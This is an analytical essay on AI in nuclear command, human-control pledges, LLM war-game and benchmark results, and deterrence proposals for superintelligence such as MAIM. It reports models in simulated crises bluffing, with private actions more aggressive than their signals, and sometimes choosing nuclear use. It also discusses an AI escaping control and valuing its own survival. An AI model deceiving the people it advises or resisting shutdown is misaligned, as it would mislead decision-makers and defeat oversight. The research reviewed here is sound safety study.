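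An AI that only recommends a response can still be dangerous, because the person who decides may be unable to check its advice. Lin describes a fully automated chain that begins with satellite data and ends with a confident recommendation to a national leader. The leader is a human "in the loop" but has no other information with which to judge the advice. Lin considers an AI application less risky if people have time to review its output, if they can compare that output with a known correct answer, and if the wider system can work without the AI. AI that recommends a nuclear response within seven minutes meets hardly any of these conditions, while AI that predicts when a missile part will fail meets them fairly well.

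The record gives little reason to automate authorisation. For a state that can already retaliate, the gain in deterrence is small, and any mistake could be irreversible. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, holds that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a launch, and in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) he sees a growing international consensus on this. *Computer Says War*, an article on AI and decisions to use force, describes automated self-defence as a separate way machines could take a country into war. Lin gives the example of an AI authorised to attack satellites with non-nuclear weapons. If those satellites also served the enemy's nuclear forces, the attack could bring nuclear war closer even though no AI had any part in nuclear command.

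Execution is already partly mechanical, but devices such as permissive action links and the safety switch at Goldsboro reduce the danger because they can only prevent a weapon's use. Replacing launch crews with a computer would increase the danger by removing people who might question an order.

Requiring a person and a machine to agree before a weapon fires would have stopped the Vincennes from firing. It would not have saved the Tornado, because the machine made the mistake and its operators accepted it. An extra human check helps only if the person has separate evidence and is free to refuse.

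### What skill and luck imply for delegation

People who credit skill, as Tertrais does, can welcome software that speeds up cross-checking, because cross-checking is what worked in the American false alarms. But they should not treat the good record as a reason to trust a machine. Trained officers achieved that record under procedures that gave them other sensors to consult and a chance to stand down, so a new system would have to establish its own record.

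People who credit luck have a strong reason to oppose automated launch. Perrow's theory implies that faster links between parts of a complex system leave less time to interrupt a failure. But if luck prevented a nuclear war in 1983, a promise to keep a human in the loop should not reassure them much, because the next person may be less lucky than Petrov. They should care more about how often anyone, person or machine, has to make such a decision within minutes. Lin points out that a country without silo-based missiles would not need to launch them on a warning that might be false, though he takes no position on whether to scrap them.

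Both sides therefore have reason to protect the weapons and communications that would survive an attack. Horowitz expects states to be less likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation the more confident they are that they can retaliate. States whose forces are easiest to destroy will be most tempted to automate, and their leaders will also have the least time to find out that an alarm is false.

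## AI as adviser in nuclear decisions, and the rules on human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Giving an AI system authority to launch would plainly break those promises. AI advice is the more pressing problem because it could affect what a leader knows and which responses officers propose without breaking them.

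Suppose a president has eight minutes to respond to a warning. One program has sorted the latest intelligence and left out a report that most of the other country's bombers are under repair, because it rated the report unimportant. Another has ranked 20 possible responses and put the top three on a screen, and waiting is not among them. The president is free to choose and nobody has broken a rule, but the software has already narrowed the choice.

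Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, describes a similar prospect, in which algorithms prepare a menu of nuclear and non-nuclear responses for leaders with little time. He also quotes Shanahan's warning that AI that merges data from many sources "may create false confidence" in what leaders believe is happening.

The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* explains that people in the loop have traditionally verified and analysed information from warning systems and dealt with technical faults, as well as giving the final order. Petrov's whole contribution in 1983 was checking of this kind. An AI adviser could take over that checking while a person still formally made the launch decision.

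Some writers think AI advice would improve nuclear decisions. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* compares it with the few minutes and very little help a president has now. A good program might let the president weigh the military effects and civilian deaths of each option more carefully. The comparison is fair, but a program cannot make up for a false warning, and staff could do much of this analysis before any crisis.

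According to AI Frontiers, leaders are unlikely to blindly follow a machine against their own judgement, since few of them lack confidence. This is probably true of leaders who already have a firm view, but the argument is weaker for those still forming one from information that software has selected.

### AI in nuclear command today

Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission. In the passage Kimball quotes, he mentioned analysing large streams of data but did not say which systems use AI.

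Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said in a 2026 interview with War on the Rocks that nuclear uses of AI were clearly a lower priority at the Pentagon, although work continued in areas such as protecting nuclear command systems from hackers. They said the Pentagon was concentrating on intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work.

Both accounts can be right, because a headquarters may depend on AI to read intelligence without connecting the AI to warning or launch systems. But that separation may not last. Kimball writes that the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. A tool bought for conventional war could then influence a nuclear decision even though nobody had classed it as nuclear AI.

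Much less is public about Russia and China, whose published statements deal mostly with the principle of human control. Russia's Perimeter system and China's work on early warning do not show how much either country relies on modern AI.

### Payne's simulated crises

Outsiders can test commercial language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, but not military systems. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues ran war games between invented countries. Most models escalated, often suddenly and in no reliable pattern, and the escalation occasionally ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a US–China game without nuclear options.

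In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave models a longer and more realistic crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself.

Every turn had the same steps:

1. The model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent.
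2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match.

Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own. They picked from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne described the actions in words and hid the numbers he used to rank them.

Separating signals from actions made bluffing measurable. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict, but at the highest levels they were more aggressive than its signals 60 per cent of the time.

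The game also had occasional random accidents, in which the program replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that model. The opponent saw the action and had to guess whether it was deliberate, much as Soviet officers had to guess in 1962 why an American U-2 was over Siberia. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games.

The table converts Payne's percentages into numbers of games. Each model has 14, because a game against itself counts twice.

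| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes or higher | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts or demonstrations, in 95 per cent of games. The second row may overstate actual use, because Payne ranks a threat of strategic strikes above the use of a tactical weapon, so a model that went straight to the threat would count in that row without having fired anything. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice.

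GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of the six without. In one of the deadline games, it held back for 18 turns and then chose a wide nuclear campaign on the nineteenth, when Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. The deadlines limited the number of turns, not thinking time, so they do not reproduce the pressure of a seven-minute decision. Payne also notes that each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so its effect is hard to isolate. Still, tests using only open-ended crises would have made GPT-5.2 look much more cautious than it was.

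Eight of the available actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them during the tournament. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of their choices. Nuclear threats seldom worked. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 actions at the nuclear level.

Part of this probably comes from the game's design. Some scenarios included a warning that a country might lose its allies if it backed down, and the instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable. A contest with a winner also gives players a reason to press on. Payne did not run the same game with human players, so nobody knows how many people would have conceded.

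### The same question five times

The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues tests something closer to an adviser's work, because each model recommends what a state should do. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, which gave about 380,000 responses.

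In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers, and Claude never recommended it.

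The models often changed their answers when the researchers repeated a prompt with the options in a different order.

| Model | Escalation prompts with five identical answers | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
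| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an officer who asks once has a one in five chance of getting that recommendation and cannot tell from it that the model usually recommends something else. Asking several times would reveal the inconsistency but would not make the advice good. Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

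The 43 per cent figure is a strict measure, because one different answer out of five counts as disagreement. At least four of the five answers agreed on 67 per cent of escalation prompts.

The models' answers also varied with the country they advised. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because real nuclear doctrines differ and some states threaten early use. Models advising China sometimes cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

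Wording had a smaller effect. Adding sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised the nuclear share by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but made no significant difference for the other five models. Some models may therefore be more likely to recommend nuclear use when an officer describes a crisis in alarming terms.

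Multiple-choice questions can also misrepresent a model. The original arms-control questions forced models to accept or refuse. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of these questions, models picked it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperation with conditions.

### What these tests can tell a government

GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 9 of Payne's 14 games (64 per cent), but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its escalation answers in the experiment by Jensen and colleagues. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave the model more opportunities to use nuclear weapons. But a 2 per cent chance on each of 16 independent turns would lead to nuclear use in only 28 per cent of games. The rest of the difference must come largely from the set-up, including opponents who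 escalated and the instruction to play a leader instead of advising one.

Neither result therefore shows how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. The tests are better evidence that a model's advice can vary with the wording, the country and the type of crisis, and sometimes for no visible reason. A government that wanted to use such a model would need to test it in the exact form its officers would use, with the same instructions and documents.

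The experiments also leave out the person who receives the advice. A cautious president might ignore a reckless recommendation, while a tired one might follow it because of automation bias. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying people and models together, and collecting experts' answers to the same scenarios for comparison.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these tests. The newer models may be more consistent or more restrained, but nobody can infer that from the old results. Any update can change a model again, so the test methods will stay useful for longer than the percentages.

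### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to AI Frontiers, this was an easy promise because neither leader would have considered handing the decision to AI. The statement covers the decision but not the warnings, assessments and recommendations that lead up to it.

National statements vary, as the Arms Control Association's fact sheet shows.

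| State | Promise | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| United States (2026) | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions | What that person must check |
| Britain and France (2022) | Human control and involvement in all actions "critical to" informing and executing decisions | Which actions are critical |
| Russia (2026) | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" | How much of the judgement can rest on AI output |
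| China (2025) | People take "the ultimate responsibility", with weapons under human control | Whether control extends to advice |
| India (2026) | Decisions on nuclear weapons stay under human control | What counts as a decision |
| Pakistan (after a 2024 UN resolution) | Supports meaningful human control and urges all nuclear states to endorse it | What Pakistan will do with its own forces |

Israel and North Korea have made no such promise. The American, British and French wording is the broadest, because "informing" a decision includes advice. But an officer who forwards an AI summary without reading the reports behind it would still count as a human in the loop. None of these statements specifies a minimum time for the decision or the information the person must have, and without both, a human decision may be little more than a formality.

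The nuclear states have not agreed on definitions, and the Arms Control Association reports no active talks among the major ones on putting the principle into practice. Russia has objected to including terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. Such terms are vague, but Russia's own phrase, "a decisive role", is no clearer.

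American law adds little. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. The policy covers how the president's decision is carried out, but not the quality of the information the president receives before making it. It does not ban any particular system.

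The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution adopted that December, calls for human control and oversight of entire nuclear command and communications systems. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice. It does not define oversight, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind governments.

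The United Nations recorded 118 votes for the resolution, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear state either voted against or abstained, so the other three abstained. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that a broader resolution on military AI had passed in committee by 166 votes to 5.

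Britain, France and the United States opposed the resolution even though they had already promised what it demanded. One plausible explanation is that the resolution covered whole systems and invited outside scrutiny, whereas their own pledges let them decide what to reveal.

In October 2026, India told a UN committee that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). At a conference on 4 December, the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear states had boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026).

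Talks on autonomous weapons in general have also moved slowly. In November 2026 governments agreed to work towards an accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The talks require consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules.

### A ceiling on the risk of accidental launch

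Civil nuclear safety offers one way to make the pledges more precise. American regulators use a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. A nuclear state could set a similar ceiling on the yearly chance of an accidental launch and refuse any AI system that would push the risk above it.

If each of nine states had a yearly risk of accidental launch at the ceiling of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one such launch in a century would be about 9 per cent. With a ceiling of one in a million, it would be about 0.1 per cent.

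Showing that a state met either ceiling would be very hard. Establishing an accident rate below one in 10,000 a year with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 years of one state's operations without an accident. The nine nuclear-armed states together have fewer than 729 years of operations. Engineers can compare their estimates for reactors with experience because reactors have run for long enough, and suffered core damage often enough.

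A state would therefore have to rely on models, whose results are very uncertain. In 2013, Barrett and colleagues used a model to estimate the yearly risk of an inadvertent US–Russian war at between 0.02 and 7 per cent. Even the low estimate is twice a ceiling of one in 10,000. Either the two countries already exceed that ceiling or the model overestimates the risk, and nobody has the data to tell which.

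The meaning of "accidental" is also unclear, because a president who orders a strike on bad AI advice has still given a valid order. If the ceiling covers only technical faults and unauthorised launches, it leaves out the main danger of AI advice. If it also covers mistaken orders, someone must estimate how a president would react to a false warning, which was the weakest step in the 2013 model.

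A ceiling on risk would be more useful if it were set relative to the existing procedure. A government could require evidence that a new system is no riskier than the procedure it replaces, without claiming to know the total risk.

### Limits on particular uses

Kimball prefers rules about what AI may do. He would keep early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch authority, and would forbid AI-assisted software from choosing targets for nuclear war plans or new targets during a war. He also wants nuclear states to report regularly to an international group of experts. His rules would still allow less dangerous uses, such as predictive maintenance, which Lin considers promising.

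Rules that require AI to be physically separate from nuclear systems are easier to write and test than rules that set a probability limit, because an engineer can check whether a cable connects two systems. But physical separation would not stop bad advice from reaching the president, because a person could read it on a screen and pass it on.

Compliance with a ban would also be hard to verify. States can count each other's missile silos by satellite, but they cannot use satellites to find out which program a staff officer uses to summarise intelligence. A state might evade a ban by calling its targeting software a planning aid. Supporters of AI advice would object that a ban on targeting software could rule out programs that help a president choose a response with fewer civilian deaths.

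### More time to decide

Kimball also wants nuclear states to give up plans for prompt retaliation. A leader with hours instead of minutes could question an AI recommendation, ask for the raw data and wait for readings from other sensors. The extra time would help against mistakes by people as well as machines, and a state could benefit from it without knowing what software its rivals use.

Proposals to take nuclear weapons off high alert long predate the current worries about AI. India has put forward a UN resolution on hair-trigger alerts since 1998, yet Russia and the United States still keep many of their warheads on high alert. A government can safely wait before launching only if its command system would survive an attack, and strengthening that system costs money and takes years. A government could also return its forces to high alert in a crisis, and the other side might take that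 as preparation for an attack.

AI might take away any extra time that governments gain for nuclear decisions. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports a warning at a forum on the nuclear ban that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis. Commanders may respond to faster analysis by speeding up operations instead of deliberating for longer. Extra time helps only if a leader can use it to find independent evidence. An officer who has looked at the radar might help a leader more in five minutes than three advisers who have all read the same AI summary could in an hour.

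## Does the nuclear record carry over to other dangerous technologies?

States have lived with nuclear weapons for eight decades, and some people infer that they can manage the next dangerous technology too. In full, the argument has four steps:

1. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945.
2. States achieved this by means that they could repeat.
3. The new technology resembles nuclear weapons in the ways that mattered.
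4. States can therefore probably manage the new technology as well.

The argument depends on two assumptions that people often leave unstated, that the nuclear record was repeatable and that the new technology is similar enough to nuclear weapons. Suppose a hospital has used a risky anaesthetic for forty years without a death and wants to switch to a new one. Its record is encouraging if careful dosing kept patients alive and the same care would work with the new drug. It is much less encouraging if several patients lived only because a nurse happened to walk in, or if the new drug harms people in ways the hospital's monitors cannot detect.

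How far the nuclear record carries over to another dangerous technology depends on how much of it was luck and on whether the technology shares the features that made nuclear weapons manageable.

### The conditions behind nuclear stability

Writers on deterrence credit at least seven conditions for the nuclear record. The table compares these with the conditions for advanced AI and for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one.

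| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few owners | Nine states | Private companies lead, and others can steal or copy models | Many states, and armed groups can adapt commercial drones |
| Scarce materials | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, but better methods reduce the number needed | Mostly ordinary electronics |
| Visible tests and forces | Explosions, silos and bombers | Data centres are visible, but abilities are not | Vehicles are visible, but their software is not |
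| Known attackers | A missile's track usually shows where it came from | Cyberattacks are hard to trace | Small drones can be hard to trace |
| Survivable retaliation | Missile submarines | Unclear | Yes, with ordinary forces |
| Obvious effects | Clear since Hiroshima | Disputed, and possibly gradual | Familiar kinds of damage |
| Time to learn | Decades | Perhaps only a few years | Years of gradual use |

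AI differs most from nuclear weapons in its materials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) includes a paper by Ankit Panda, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He points out that only two isotopes are suitable for the core of a nuclear weapon. Inspectors can therefore calculate from physics roughly how much material a bomb needs, and check that none is missing. Nobody can calculate a dangerous quantity of chips in the same way, because an AI system's abilities also depend on its data, design and training.

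Nuclear weapons were sometimes hard to detect. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, American aircraft picked up radioactive particles, but analysts disagreed about what had produced them. Panda adds that President Truman seems to have doubted long afterwards that the Soviets had a bomb. An AI breakthrough would leave no fallout to collect. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that rivals who cannot measure each other's AI may both expect to win a war.

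The missing threat of retaliation could matter even more. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a nuclear standoff with a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. A nuclear attacker has to weigh the losses from retaliation, so a more destructive war is easier to deter. The size of the disaster has no such effect in the paper's model of an AI race, because a state's rival is assumed in the model to go ahead anyway, so waiting does not reduce the risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent whether a state races or waits, the catastrophe gives it no reason to wait, however bad it would be.

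That assumption may be too pessimistic. If one country's pause would lead the other to slow down, or if racing makes both careless about safety, then waiting does reduce the risk, and the size of the disaster matters again. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to weaken safety practices, which gives each side a selfish reason for restraint.

States also had time to learn about nuclear weapons, although the early years were the most dangerous. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline 18 years after Hiroshima, after the worst superpower crises. A new technology should therefore be compared with the nuclear world of 1945 to 1962, not with the average of the past 81 years. Rendall and colleagues note that states still have no crisis procedures for AI more capable than people, and that AI coding agents may already be speeding up AI development.

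Autonomous weapons lack several of the nuclear conditions but may not need them. When Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the armed forces involved could investigate and change their procedures, which would not be possible after a nuclear war. The record of other conventional weapons is a better precedent, except where autonomous weapons threaten nuclear forces or speed up a crisis between nuclear states.

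Nobody knows which of the seven conditions were essential, because they all come from a single case. Biological weapons offer a second one.

### The ban on biological weapons

Biological weapons meet few of the conditions. Their materials are cheap, a weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant, and an attack can look like a natural outbreak. States chose to ban them instead of relying on deterrence. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling them, took effect in 1975.

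The ban has held better against use than against cheating. No state is confirmed to have used biological weapons on a large scale in war since 1975. But the Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. The treaty had no inspectors, and talks on adding verification collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

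States agreed to give up biological weapons, which shows that they can refuse a whole class of weapons even when it is easy to make and hide. But many generals considered biological weapons unreliable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. Governments and companies expect far more from AI. The Soviet Union also gained little from its secret biological weapons programme, whereas a state that secretly built a much more capable AI might gain a great deal.

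### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most developed attempt to apply nuclear deterrence to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then head of Scale AI. They write about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They named their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction.

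The threat is that states will sabotage any rival AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. It should deter as follows:

1. A state sees a rival approaching superintelligence. It fears that the rival will dominate it or lose control of the AI.
2. It threatens to disrupt the project, first with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, then if necessary with missile strikes on data centres or wider hostilities.
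3. The rival concludes that it would probably lose the project before finishing it, or have to risk a war to protect it.
4. The rival slows down and negotiates.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think states already have the motive and the means to do this. To make the arrangement more stable, they want governments to explain what would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities, and let each other verify what the centres are doing.

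Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) differs from nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction depends on retaliating after an attack, but MAIM depends on attacking first, which they compare to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The long peace is at best evidence about retaliation, so it is a poor precedent for MAIM. The effort to stop other states from getting the bomb is a closer precedent, and no rival used force to prevent the Soviet Union from testing one in 1949 or China in 1964.

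### Could a state tell when to attack?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are a poor guide to progress in AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had cost much less to develop than its American rivals, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. A spy agency could also overestimate a rival's progress. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistaking this for a bid for superintelligence, and sabotaging the project.

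Even a good intelligence agency could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and the agency correctly flags 90 per cent of those but also 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It would flag 18 real bids and 49 harmless projects, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false. Missile warning officers could compare satellite data with radar data, but there may be no equally independent check on an AI project.

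Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when its threat should apply but needs a working threat to get the inspections. Governments have agreed to inspections for other reasons, such as saving money or calming public fear, so the circle could be broken, but MAIM would be weakest at the start.

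Rivals would also have to decide what should trigger an attack. A nuclear strike is a single unmistakable event, whereas a company can improve its AI in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, call this the "salami slicing problem". Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors. They cite projections that this would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. They add that the line need not be precise. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival seems eager to test the threshold.

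MIRI thinks that line is dangerously late and wants states to restrict the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres instead. Both are easier to observe than an AI's abilities, but restricting them would also delay many harmless uses. The growing role of AI in AI research strengthens MIRI's objection, because there may be no obvious point at which AI starts to replace researchers rather than help them.

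### Would sabotage deter anyone?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of the research organisation RAND, raised the more basic problem that a state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or a rival destroys it. If the two losses are about equal, the state might as well keep going and hope that the sabotage fails.

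MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay an AI project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects but never stopped them. A state that wanted a stronger deterrent would have to threaten something other than the project, which would bring it closer to war.

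Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. The threat could steer a rival away from the riskiest methods, and the rival would use up money and effort protecting its project against sabotage. This is reasonable, but slowing a rival down achieves much less than the comparison with mutual assured destruction suggests.

The threat of sabotage may also be hard to believe. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might be too frightened to carry out the sabotage. If AI projects became well protected against hackers, only missile threats would remain, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider those dangerously unstable in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states begin with mild sabotage to give the other side a chance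 to back down. That requires each government to interpret the other's steps correctly, and historians still disagree about how the Soviet Union interpreted Able Archer in 1983.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China would then act, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM would slow AI development by at least six months. The figures are personal judgements, but they show how a plausible argument becomes doubtful when it depends on three uncertain steps.

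### The debate in 2026

Some critics of MAIM have since proposed alternatives. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. They draw on the Cold War developments that stabilised the superpower rivalry. Their approach resembles putting missiles on submarines, because a state that can survive a setback has less reason to strike early, but it conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war.

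Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a public agreement to punish any state or company that defects, with a penalty larger than its gain. This would address the RAND objection, since cheating would leave a party worse off than stopping. But a party that cheated successfully might be too powerful to punish. Manheim's unusual answer is that the agreement would also set out how a future superintelligence should remedy the cheating that created it.

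Deterring states does not deter an AI system that has escaped human control. *We're all going to die?*, a 2026 essay by the political scientist Seva Gunitsky, points out that such a system has no cities or population to threaten. Its operators could threaten to switch it off, but that works only if the system anticipates the threat and values its own survival. Copies may also be running elsewhere. Gunitsky considers civilian control of the military a better comparison, which a government has to maintain permanently.

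The columnist Andreas Kluth also doubts that stable deterrence is the right model. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, he compares the AI race to Schelling's brinkmanship, in which rivals raise a shared risk that neither fully controls. If that comparison holds, the relevant nuclear precedent is the Cuban missile crisis rather than the calmer years that followed.

### What specialists concluded at the 2026 roundtable

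On 10 February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks to discuss what AI policy could learn from the nuclear age. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, was its partner and funder. The participants found the comparison useful but incomplete.

Participants saw ownership as a major difference between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments built and controlled nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead AI development and sell the results. Several participants therefore thought the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, was a misleading model for AI. They were also sceptical of copying the treaties and inspections that limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and favoured smaller steps such as shared testing methods and limits on especially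 dangerous uses.

Panda's paper explains why an AI treaty would be difficult. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they got access to civil nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear states would work towards disarmament. An AI treaty would need a comparable bargain between the countries that lead in AI and those that do not, which Panda thinks would be hard to find.

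Other lessons may transfer more easily. One panellist argued that slow human diplomacy had helped calm nuclear crises, while military plans for AI prioritise speed. Panda stressed that misperception and badly run organisations had caused some of the most dangerous nuclear moments, so a well-designed AI system could still be unsafe if the people using it were careless. He recommended vetting the people who operate powerful military AI, as the United States vets those who handle nuclear weapons.

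### What skill and luck each imply

If skill prevented nuclear war, the record is somewhat encouraging, because it suggests that rivals can learn to manage a terrible danger together. But that skill lay in particular practices, such as independent sensors, safety switches and direct contact between governments, and a new technology lacks their protection until somebody builds equivalents. Governments also adopted many nuclear safeguards after frightening mistakes, which is a reason to be wary of any technology whose first serious mistake might be irreversible.

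Someone who thinks the world got through the nuclear age partly by luck should draw a harsher conclusion, that its survival is a reason not to build a second system with similar risks. If the risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, the chance of a century without one is about 37 per cent. Adding a second, independent technology with the same yearly risk of catastrophe cuts the chance of a century without either disaster to about 13 per cent.

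This conclusion might not hold if AI also reduced nuclear risk, for instance by helping to verify arms control agreements, a possibility that Rendall and colleagues mention. If AI halved a nuclear risk of 1 per cent a year, the world would be safer overall as long as AI added less than half a percentage point of comparable risk a year. People who distrust the nuclear record should ask for good evidence of such a net benefit before accepting it, since nobody can yet measure either the reduction or the added risk well.

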